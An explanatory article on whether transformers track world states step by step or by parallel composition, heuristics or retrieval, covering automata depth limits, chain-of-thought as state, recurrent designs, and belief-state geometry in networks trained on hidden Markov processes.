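# Do Transformers Step World States Forward Internally, or Predict by Shortcut?

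## What it means to step a world state forward

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, and researchers also train small ones on narrower material, such as the move lists of board games. One list from the game Othello begins D3, C5, D6. A network that predicts the fourth move well must account for what the first three did to the board, although it never receives a picture of the board. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, ask how transformers do this, and in particular whether they keep a record of the situation and update it one event at a time.

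A world state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment in the situation a text or move list describes, such as the colours of all the discs at one point in a game of Othello. Three moves of Othello are enough to show why a world state can be hard to track. Players take turns placing two-sided black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and every enclosed disc turns over. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Black plays D3, which turns D4 black. White plays C5, which turns D5 white, and Black plays D6, which turns it black again. White's only legal moves are now C3, C7, E3 and E7. D5 has changed colour twice, although the move list never mentions it.

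### Inside one prediction

A transformer works on tokens. In a list of Othello moves, each move is one token, and in ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word. Each token position holds a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. This vector initially encodes the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer reads it and adds another vector to it.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings information to a position from itself and from earlier positions: it computes a weight for each of them and adds a weighted mix of what they hold. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. The other part, a small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at one position without using any other. With H standing for the vectors at all positions, a layer computes

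H ← H + attention(H), and then H ← H + MLP(H).

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each pass uses the same number of layers whether the list holds three moves or sixty, which limits how many updates the network can make in sequence during a pass. To write a longer text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

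### Two claims under the word "simulator"

"Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, starts from this loop of predicting and appending. Janus thought people were wrong to treat GPT models as agents with goals or as oracles that answer questions, and compared the models to the laws of physics instead. On this view, the model supplies a rule for how text develops. The characters and scenes in the text, which janus called simulacra, develop under that rule but are distinct from it, just as people and rocks are distinct from the laws of physics they obey.

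The essay was influential and drew objections. One critic, Habryka, said that "the core thesis is wrong", according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients*. Habryka reserved the word "simulator" for a process that learns how a system changes from one moment to the next and applies that change repeatedly until it reaches the time of interest, and doubted that GPT-4 worked this way.

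Habryka's counterexample used a hash function, which turns a message into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page shows the code first and then the message. The person who made the page started with the message and computed the code from it. To retrace those steps, a network would need to start with the message it has to predict. So at least some prediction problems require something other than re-enacting the process that produced the text.

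Zack M. Davis replied that language models "probably don't work by time-stepping forward a simulation" but that the essay had still captured the most surprising development of recent years in AI. Another commenter in the exchange pulled apart two readings that the word had run together. Here they will go by the names of the text-level claim and the internal claim:

- The text-level claim is that sampling from GPT is a simulation whose state is the text. GPT encodes the rule that leads from one text to a slightly longer one.
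- The internal claim is that the network represents the world behind the text and predicts by applying a transition rule to that representation. The commenter regarded this as a misreading of the essay.

The text-level claim is close to true by construction, because for a given network the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. One participant objected that text is a poor candidate for a state. A storyteller may imagine a princess in a blue dress and never mention the dress, so the words describe only part of the scene. That seems right about stories, but the text-level claim still holds, because any dress colour the network represents was computed from the text. Whether the network represents one is a question about the internal claim, and observing the loop from outside will not answer it.

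In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe a user asking Gemini 3 (Fast), a Google model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. Each reply continued the text plausibly, but no number fits all three, so no fixed number was governing them. Mozer and colleagues point out that a model could also pass this test without a hidden number, by choosing replies that agree with its earlier ones. They acknowledge that some newer models may have learned to avoid this failure. An observer can't learn much about the mechanism from either a pass or a failure, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

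### Four ways to reach the same answer

The internal claim has a standard form. If s stands for the world state and x for an event, then

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where f is the transition rule. Computing states in this way, each from the one before it and the latest event, is stepping. It is only one of the ways to find out where things stand after a series of events, and a short example brings out the differences. The peach is in Box 1 and Box 2 is empty. Put the watch into Box 1. Move the peach from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the watch from Box 1. The text then continues "Box 2 contains the", and the network has to supply "peach".

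A network that steps a world state forward computes the arrangement after each event, in order. After the first event, Box 1 holds the peach and the watch. After the second, Box 1 holds only the watch and Box 2 holds the peach. After the third, Box 1 is empty. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a layer-by-layer version of this algorithm, which makes one update per layer because each update can begin only after the previous one has finished.

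Parallel composition works on the events themselves. Each event is an instruction that turns any arrangement into another, and two instructions in a row make up a single longer one. A network could merge the second and third events into "peach from Box 1 to Box 2, watch out of Box 1" while it keeps the first event as it is. In the next round it merges "watch into Box 1" with that result. The watch cancels out, and what remains is "peach from Box 1 to Box 2". Applied to the starting arrangement, this gives the exact answer, yet the network never computed the arrangement in which the watch sat alone in Box 1. In symbols, with fᵢ for the effect of event i,

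s₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(s₀))) = ((f₃ ∘ f₂) ∘ f₁)(s₀).

The grouping doesn't change the result, so a network can merge many pairs at once. Three events take two rounds, and 1,024 events take ten.

A heuristic is a local rule that is usually right on the training data but does not follow from the full dynamics. One possible heuristic here is that an object is in whichever box the text last mentioned with it. This rule correctly places the peach in Box 2, but it wrongly places the watch in Box 1, because the last sentence that mentions them together describes the watch being taken out. The rule would score well on text where people rarely remove things. A network might also add up many such rules, each covering a few situations, and its output on ordinary examples could be hard to distinguish from that of an exact calculation.

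In query-time retrieval, the network does not compute the boxes' contents while it reads the events. Once the words "Box 2 contains the" arrive, attention at the final position gathers the phrases that bear on Box 2, and the probability of "peach" rises. A question about Box 1 would be harder because the network would have to collect two objects and two departures and cancel them against each other. Transformers are well suited to this strategy because they keep the whole input available, whereas older recurrent networks had to compress it into a state as they read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use this strategy or gradually build a record of all the boxes.

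The four can overlap. Retrieval concerns when the network computes the result, while a heuristic rule concerns whether that result follows from the dynamics, so a network can fetch the relevant phrases late and then apply a crude rule to them. Li and colleagues describe trained networks that use an easy feature to rule out some final states and composition to choose among the rest.

### Two senses of "shortcut"

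The literature uses "shortcut" for both parallel composition and heuristic rules, which causes confusion. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for an exact computation that reproduces every state of a step-by-step process of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Saying that a network "predicts by shortcut" can therefore mean that it found an efficient algorithm or that it relies on an unsound rule.

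The senses of "shortcut" can overlap in practice, because an exact method that a network has only partly learned behaves like an unreliable rule of thumb. Consider a light switch that each input either flips or leaves alone, where the task is to say whether the light is on. A transformer can do this exactly with one layer. Attention adds up the flips over the whole sequence, and the MLP checks whether the total is odd. This is a shortcut in the exact sense, but it depends on a count that is unnecessary when stepping the state forward. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which flips made up half of the inputs on average, then changed the proportion. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, and it fell on sequences whose counts had been rare in training. This is consistent with the MLP having learned odd and even only for familiar totals. A recurrent network,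 which updates one state at every input, kept perfect accuracy.

### Three questions and the tools for them

Discussions of "world models" tend to merge three questions: whether the network represents a state, how it computes that state, and whether it performs look-ahead, meaning internal computation about future moves, words or states that changes the present output. Even when a network clearly represents a state, any of the four mechanisms could be computing it. A network could represent the exact Othello board and list the legal moves without computing anything about what follows them. A chess network that receives the current position as input has no past to reconstruct, but it may still work through the consequences of a move.

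One method researchers use to study these questions is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a specific fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes during a forward pass. Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes, one for each object in their data, to identify which of seven boxes, if any, held the object. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that place in the network, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may even compute the fact itself, since a classifier that receives a faithful record of three Othello moves could learn to work out the board from them. For this reason researchers often prefer linear probes, which can only take weighted sums. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because it may be at another position or in a form the probe cannot read.

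Activation patching tests for use. The researcher prepares a clean text and a corrupted one, say the box story above and the same story with a lamp in place of the peach. The network runs on the corrupted text, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites its activations with those from the clean run. If D is the log probability of "peach" minus that of "lamp", the score that Li and colleagues use is

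(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted).

A value near 1 means the transplanted activations were enough to restore the clean answer, and a value near 0 means they made little or no difference. The test locates information that the output depends on, but it does not determine what form that information takes. A score of 0 does not prove that the location is irrelevant, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

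Ablation switches a part of the network off, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If the model then answers questions about removed objects incorrectly but still answers all others correctly, that part contributes to handling removals. But other parts may compensate and hide its role, and an unnatural value such as zero can disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the part's function. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations, such as one that a probe associates with "peach in Box 2". If the answer changes to match, the direction can control behaviour. This is weaker evidence that the network relies on that direction when nobody intervenes, especially if the added vector is far larger than anything that occurs in normal use.

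To learn how a state comes about, researchers apply these methods at many layers and positions, since the mechanisms should leave different traces. For the three box events the expectations are roughly these:

| Mechanism | What the activations should contain |
|---|---|
| Stepping | The contents of both boxes after each event, with earlier arrangements in shallower layers |
| Parallel composition | The net effects of groups of events, then the final contents, with some arrangements in between missing |
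| Heuristic rule | The output of the rule, including its mistakes, such as a watch still in Box 1 |
| Query-time retrieval | Before the question, objects and boxes as the text mentions them; after it, the contents of the box in question only |

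## What a fixed number of layers allows

A transformer that follows a game of Othello by stepping the board state forward can step only about as many times as it has layers. At layer 5, for example, attention at the current token reads the vectors of earlier tokens as layer 4 left them, and cannot use what layer 5 or later layers compute there. So if the network finishes a state at layer L of one token, the next token can use that state only from layer L + 1 onwards.

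In the opening D3, C5, D6, Black's D6 turns the disc on D5 only because White's C5 had just made that disc white. If the network completes the board after C5 at layer 3, layers 1 to 3 at the D6 token cannot use that board. The board after D6 is then ready at layer 4 at the earliest, and the board after the next move at layer 5. Mozer and colleagues argue the same for any update of the form sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where each state is computed in a deeper layer than the last until the network has no layers left.

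Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, has eight layers, while a game can run to 60 moves. A component that worked out which discs each move turns would need its own results from earlier moves as input, but only later layers can read those results. Whatever the network takes from earlier positions must therefore be unfinished in some way, perhaps a guess that later layers correct or the finished colours of only part of the board.

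Mozer and colleagues suspect the same delay behind some lapses in conversation. A user told Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off work, pulled out a fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model's advice on footwear assumed a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, the model answered that this was highly likely. In earlier experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model, the meaning of an ambiguous word was resolved only in deep layers, which left the shallow layers of later tokens with the ambiguous version. The explanation for Gemini is inferred from this different model, and Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make the error much less often.

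The number of layers a network needs depends on the longest chain of updates in which each depends on the one before. This chain may be much shorter than the list of events, because the network can make independent updates in parallel. For example, it can track two people in a building at the same time, since one person's movements don't change where the other is.

### Four rearrangements, two ways

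Rearranging a row of objects is a convenient test case because every event can affect every object. Write 213 for the instruction "the object in first place goes to second, the object in second place goes to first, and the third stays". Four such instructions, applied to the row A B C, give:

| Event | Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 213 | B A C |
| a₂ | 132 | B C A |
| a₃ | 321 | A C B |
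| a₄ | 312 | C B A |

This is the sequential algorithm. To write out the layer-by-layer version that Li and colleagues describe, let h(t, l) be what token position t holds after layer l, and let a product such as a₁a₂ mean "first a₁, then a₂". With s₀ as the starting row,

h(t, l) = aₜ for l < t,

h(t, t) = h(t−1, t−1) · h(t, t−1) = sₜ₋₁aₜ = sₜ,

h(t, l) = sₜ for l > t.

Each position holds its own instruction until the layer where the previous state becomes available, then makes one update and keeps the result.

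Parallel composition starts by combining pairs of instructions instead. Combining a₁ and a₂ means tracking where an object in each place ends up after both. An object in first place moves to second and then to third, one in second place moves to first and stays there, and one in third place stays there and then moves to second, so a₁a₂ = 312. In the same way, a₃a₄ = 213. Combining these two results gives 321, which turns A B C into C B A, as before.

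The general version is an associative scan:

h(t, 0) = aₜ,

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l−1) · h(t, l−1),

where the first factor drops out if it would refer to a position before the first event. After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ events up to that point, or of all of them if there are fewer. In the example, the row after the third event, A C B, does appear in the network. But it appears at the third position after layer 2, by which time the fourth position has its own answer and has not used it.

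For 100 events, the sequential algorithm needs about 100 dependent layers. The scan needs seven, because six rounds of doubling cover only 64 events and seven cover 128.

Liu and colleagues proved that a scan of this kind works for every finite automaton, meaning any system with a fixed, finite set of states in which the current state and the next event determine the next state. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of events. Their construction takes some liberties with the architecture, however. It needs different weights for each input length, and it leaves out the residual connections through which layers add to what is already there. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, gave a construction for a more standard transformer with

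4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers for n events, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 events that comes to 33. It is a good deal more than seven, but 80 layers, the depth of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, would cover more than 260,000 events. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote somewhat longer inputs for a given depth, because they leave out the rounding.)

The scan can require a very wide network, which the layer count doesn't reflect. Each position has to hold a rule that gives the resulting state for any starting state, and in the proof by Liu and colleagues the network's width grows with the number of possible states. Five objects have a manageable 120 possible orders. An Othello board has 64 squares that can each be empty, black or white, which allows up to 3⁶⁴ arrangements, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The theorem still holds for such a system, but the network it describes would be impossibly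 wide. There is also no obvious compact way to represent the combined effect of two Othello moves, since the discs the second move turns depend on what is already on the board. The existence of the scan therefore doesn't show how a network could follow a board game.

### Why five objects are harder than three

Some automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Counting the flips of the light switch, for example, took a single layer. Tracking a row of three objects is nearly as easy, although the order of events matters there.

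Each of the six rearrangements of three objects shifts everything forward by 0, 1 or 2 places, with the last place wrapping round to the first, and then may swap the first two places. The four instructions above have shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 2, and all but the last include a swap. Each swap reverses the direction of every later shift. One layer can count the swaps before each instruction to find the direction of its shift, and a second layer can add up the shifts, giving 0 − 1 + 2 − 2 = −1. One place back is the same as two places forward. The three swaps reduce to one, and a shift of two places forward followed by a swap gives 321, the same answer as the other two methods. In principle, two layers are enough for any number of instructions.

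An automaton is solvable if it breaks down in a similar way, into counters that wrap round and memory cells that an event can overwrite, with each part depending only on the parts before it. Building on a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the number of events. For a walker on a line with a wall at each end, two layers are enough however long the line is. The network finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then.

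The method stops working with five objects. Counting swaps still separates the 120 rearrangements into 60 even and 60 odd. But the even ones form a group called A5, which can't be broken down further into counters.

Computer scientists describe how hard this makes the problem using two classes of circuit, NC1 and TC0. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A circuit in NC1 combines signals two at a time, and its number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A circuit in TC0 has a fixed number of stages, but each gate can count over any number of signals at once. In both classes, the total number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. One forward pass of a transformer with ordinary numerical precision fits into TC0, because it has a fixed number of layers and attention can average over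 the whole input. Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking five permuted objects is as hard as any problem in NC1.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most researchers believe that the reverse is false, but nobody had proved it by June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* called the underlying question a central open problem. Liu and colleagues' negative result is therefore conditional: unless the two classes are equal, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track five permuted objects at every length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about A5 in *Ceiling of a Task*. They claim that on long random sequences, one pass can do no better than guess among the 60 possible results. This also assumes that the classes differ, because if they were equal, some TC0 circuit would get every sequence right.

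The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give a length at which a particular network must fail. For any fixed length, a deep enough network exists. Even a logarithmic number of layers probably can't solve some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, as Merrill and Sabharwal note, though this again depends on an unproved assumption.

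### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 events. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs passed 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The harder automata needed deeper networks. But training was erratic, and some runs got worse as they went on. When the researchers hid most of the correct states during training on five objects, the transformers often failed to find a good solution, while a recurrent network still did well.

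He and his colleagues found a case in which a solution exists but their networks didn't learn it. They used a solvable group with 60 elements that doesn't reduce to plain counting, so a fixed number of layers should be enough in theory. On sequences of 128 events, their networks were right one time in four, which is exactly the accuracy they would get by working out the part of the answer that counting reveals and guessing the rest.

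The same team measured how many events a network could follow on A5 in one pass when training supplied the correct result after every event. Two-layer networks followed about 8 events, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Two rounds of pairwise combination would cover only four events, so the two-layer networks must have combined more than two at a time. Eight rounds would cover 256 events, more than twice as many as the eight-layer networks followed.

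Merrill and Sabharwal ran a larger test on A5, with sequences of up to 1,024 events and 6 to 24 layers. They recorded the longest length n at which the best network of each depth d still reached 95% accuracy, and fitted

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Doubling the number of events required about five more layers. The formula gives 16 layers for 100 events, twice what He and colleagues needed for a similar length, but the two teams trained their networks differently and used different measures of success. Adding width helped far less than adding layers, since doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more events. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors more than 800,000 numbers long to follow 100 events.

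These curves are consistent with some form of parallel composition and hard to reconcile with using one layer per event. We can't identify the algorithm from the curves alone, because that requires examining the activations of trained networks.

### Carrying the state in text

A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate states. Each token it outputs becomes input to the next forward pass, where every layer can use it. If a model writes down the current order of five objects after each event, each new order takes only one update. Tracking a hundred events then requires writing a hundred orders, but the number of layers no longer matters much.

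Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose treating such text as the state of a computation. If S₀ is the user's input, M is one run of the network that produces a token, and ⊕ means appending that token to the text, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

Levy and colleagues compare a transformer generating text to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word, and only what is on the board carries over to the next interval. In practice, programs cache the vectors of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. According to Levy and colleagues, this doesn't change the argument, because the network would compute the same vectors from the same tokens.

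Text can work as a state without being a readable account of the computation. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number can be computed from the earlier ones. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten whenever it reads a number back. The program would work just as well, but a reader who assumed these were the Catalan numbers themselves would be wrong about all of them. A program could also write only every second number and recompute the missing ones each time.

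How much a fixed-depth transformer can compute depends on how much text it writes. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) cites the result that a fixed-depth transformer that writes ℓ tokens can simulate a circuit with ℓ gates. However, Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model stays within TC0 if the number of written tokens grows only logarithmically with the input length. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, don't add depth either. He and colleagues explain that the network can process them all in one pass because their content is fixed in advance.

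Writing a state down also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Mozer and colleagues tried their number-guessing game on Gemini 3 Thinking, which writes out intermediate reasoning. The model wrote that it had chosen 42, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower".

### Loops in depth and loops over time

Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as a wasteful way to keep track of everyday facts. People talk themselves through a calculus problem, but they don't need to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related. The alternative is recurrence, in which the network feeds some of its internal activity back into itself. Mozer and colleagues sort the designs by where the loop runs and by how many input tokens the network takes in per turn of the loop:

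| Loop runs through | Several tokens per turn | One token per turn | Several turns per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Looped and universal transformers | Recirculation | No example found |
| Time steps | Block-recurrent transformers | Mamba, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | DeltaProduct |
| Both | Recurrent memory transformer | Feedback transformer | Coconut |

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times over the whole input, which makes the network deeper without adding weights. It must still compute the state after one event at a shallower depth than the state after the next, so ten passes through a block of eight layers allow no more dependent updates than an ordinary network with 80 layers.

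Merrill and Sabharwal nevertheless prove that a looped transformer can simulate a finite automaton on inputs of any length. The two claims are compatible because their network repeats its block more often as the input grows, about log₂ n times for n events, and composes events in parallel. Stepping through the events one at a time would take a number of repetitions proportional to n. With a fixed number of repetitions, neither method works for inputs of every length. He et al. draw the same conclusion about a fixed number of "latent" reasoning steps, in which a model such as Coconut feeds a vector back into itself instead of a written word.

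The feedback transformer sends signals from deep layers at one token to shallow layers at the next. The finished state is then available from the first layer, and the model can keep updating it for as long as the input lasts. Training is slow because the model must finish each token before starting the next, whereas an ordinary transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once.

Mamba and similar recurrent designs pass information from token to token within a layer. Their updates are linear, so a computer can combine them in parallel, which makes training quick. According to Mozer and colleagues, most of these designs can express no more than an ordinary transformer. DeltaNet is a partial exception, because a variant whose updates can also reverse the sign of a stored value can track states that a fixed-depth transformer cannot, and it still trains in parallel.

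## Small trained tasks: permutations, hidden Markov processes and tree search

In principle, a transformer can track a row of shuffled objects by updating their order one shuffle at a time or by composing the shuffles in parallel. To find out what trained networks do, Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five. They trained language models to give the order of the objects after every permutation, and held back a tenth of the data for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, an open 12-layer model already trained on ordinary text.

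### How to tell the algorithms apart

Their main test was activation patching between two sequences that differ only in the first permutation and therefore end in different orders. At a chosen layer, the researchers overwrote the first few positions of one run with those of the other. At the bottom of the network, overwriting the first position is enough to change the answer, because nothing else differs. In deeper layers, later positions have already picked up information about the first permutation, so the researchers must overwrite more of them. The number they must overwrite should grow differently under each algorithm, and so should the number of states that a probe can read:

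| Algorithm | Positions to overwrite | States a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping | One more per layer | One more per layer |
| Associative scan | Twice as many per layer | Twice as many per layer |
| Counting swaps and shifts (three objects only) | Few at first, then all at once | Few at first, then all at once |

The trained networks fell into two groups. In one, both measures grew roughly as the scan predicts. The other used a variant of the scan that first works out one simple property of the answer. Li and colleagues found no evidence of stepping or of the counting method.

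A 12-layer network that made one update per layer could get only about the first twelve orders right, so stepping alone could not have solved this task. It is more surprising that the networks didn't learn the counting method, which needs only a fixed number of layers for three objects. The patterns also don't prove that a network runs a textbook scan because, as Li and colleagues point out, an algorithm has to produce its pattern, but a different mechanism might produce the same one. Attention gave some independent support for a scan. In the scan group, the strongest connections formed a tree whose branches reached further back in later layers, though the tree had redundant and crossing branches and may have been several trees laid over one another.

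### Parity first

The second group starts with parity. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. In the earlier notation, 213, 132 and 321 are odd because each takes one swap, while 312 is even because it takes two. The combined effect of a sequence is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations. The sequence 213, 132, 321, 312 contains three, so its combined effect is odd, which leaves only 213, 132 and 321 of the six possible results.

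A parity-first network computes the parity of the whole sequence in its early layers. It then uses a scan-like procedure to find the rest of the answer, which in the example means choosing 321 from the three candidates. Around the second layer, a probe trained on one of the three-object networks gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if the network had computed only the parity by then.

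Li and colleagues also found attention heads that seemed to count odd permutations. In a parity-first network for three objects, one head paid significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths they checked. No head in the scan group did so at more than 6% of lengths. Patching showed that the parity affected the output. When the two sequences ended in orders of the same parity, the number of positions to overwrite grew as in an ordinary scan. When the parities differed, patching a range of middle layers restored other aspects of the correct answer but left its parity wrong.

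Parity gives exact but partial information about the order, so a network that uses it isn't necessarily guessing. The parity-first networks seem to be weaker at the second half of the calculation, where they work out the rest of the order. Both groups were almost perfect up to some length, usually close to the 100 permutations they had trained on, and then got much worse. But the parity-first networks still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong. In the scan group, accuracy on parity and order fell together, generally at a greater length than in the parity-first group.

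Li and colleagues suspect that parity-first networks combine the remaining information by a brittle method that may rely on memorised cases. This may be partly because the information is hard to combine on its own. With three objects, each swap reverses the direction of later shifts, so a network can't add up the shifts from two parts of a sequence without also knowing how many swaps one of the parts contains. The networks also paired up the orders differently between training runs when they set parity aside.

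The difference appears early in training. In one experiment, five GPT-2 networks trained on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then 25, then 50 and finally all 100. Once all five had mastered 25, the two that learned the scan could already handle 50, but the three that learned the parity-first method could not.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Runs that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods, one the scan and the other the parity-first method. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned the scan if they had trained on text beforehand and the parity-first method if they had not. Model size made little difference.

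Parity-first networks learned to get the parity right across all 100 positions before they began to get the full order right, while scan networks improved on both together. To influence which method a network learned, Li and colleagues therefore first trained some networks to predict only whether the result was odd or even. When then trained on full permutations, these networks learned the parity-first method. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which would otherwise have learned the scan.

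A different preliminary task had the opposite effect. The networks were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents made of permutation symbols. Each document had a few "topics" that made some symbols more common than others. After this training, the networks always learned the scan. Documents with evenly random symbols made no difference, so the statistics of the documents must have mattered, though it's unclear why they favoured the scan. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore do equally well at the training length and still use different algorithms that fail in different ways.

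### Beliefs about a hidden state

A sequence of permutations leads to exactly one correct order, but other sequences often leave some doubt about the state behind them. A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such sequences. It moves at random among hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict them as well as possible by tracking a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

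Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent these probabilities. One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own token (A, B or C). Suppose that at each move the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and goes to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2.

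Write the belief as a row of probabilities η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the process goes from state i to state j and emits x. After token x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who begins with no information gives each state a probability of one third. After the token A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

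The next symbol is B. The process has moved once more, so before accounting for B, the probability of state 1 is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and each of the others has 0.26. The states emit B with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and multiplying by these gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, which add up to 0.304. Dividing by this total gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still makes state 1 more likely than state 3.

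This is stepping applied to probabilities. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from this process. The hidden state changed less often than in the example, and the tokens revealed more about it. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the correct beliefs from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream. Plotting the probe's output for every possible input produced the fractal. A probe fitted to a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and refitted the probe, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so a probe could not produce the fractal from just any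 set of activations.

However, there is a simpler explanation for this result. In Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that predicts the next token well could appear to represent beliefs merely because it represents its own predictions.

A second process rules this explanation out. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information it didn't need to predict the next token. No single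 layer contained the whole belief, but the probe could recover it from all the layers together.

More training brings the representation closer to the correct beliefs, but perhaps only up to a point. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 networks on Mess3 for ten times as long, and both their predictions and the probe's accuracy kept improving. In one network trained for a hundred times as long, the probe's error eventually rose and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network may be converging on a nearby representation because a transformer of finite size can't express the exact beliefs.

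### How attention approximates the update

The fractal shows which state the network represents, but not how the network computes it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network contains a circuit for updating beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) investigated this by analyzing the internal workings of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

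They found that attention treats each token as a separate piece of evidence and adds up the effects. If p(z) is the belief an observer would hold after seeing only token z, π is the starting belief and x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, attention computes roughly

π + Σₛ (1 − 3x)ᵈ⁻ˢ (p(zₛ) − π),

where the sum runs over all positions s up to the current position d. The factor 1 − 3x makes older tokens count for less, since the process may have moved on since then. In the worked example it is 0.55. The token A by itself raises the probability of state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, an increase of 0.267. One token later, this contribution has shrunk to 0.147.

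After A and B, the sum gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), fairly close to the exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The error is larger after a long run of As, when the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.93 instead of the exact 0.82. The sum overshoots because it counts every A as if the others had not already made state 1 likely.

The activations matched this account in some detail. Attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and fell at the predicted rate, and the vectors that attention added pointed towards the corners of the triangle. Between attention and the MLP, the activations formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which differs from the one for correct beliefs. The MLP then stretched and compressed this fractal into nearly the correct shape, working on each position separately without using the belief at the previous position. The match was closest when the tokens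 were moderately informative and weakened gradually outside that range.

The theory also made a non-obvious prediction, that a single attention head should have trouble when x is greater than one third. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative and the process tends to leave its current state, so an A one token ago is evidence against state 1, while an A two tokens ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, which makes it hard for one head to give the two tokens opposite effects. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks did worse in this case. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

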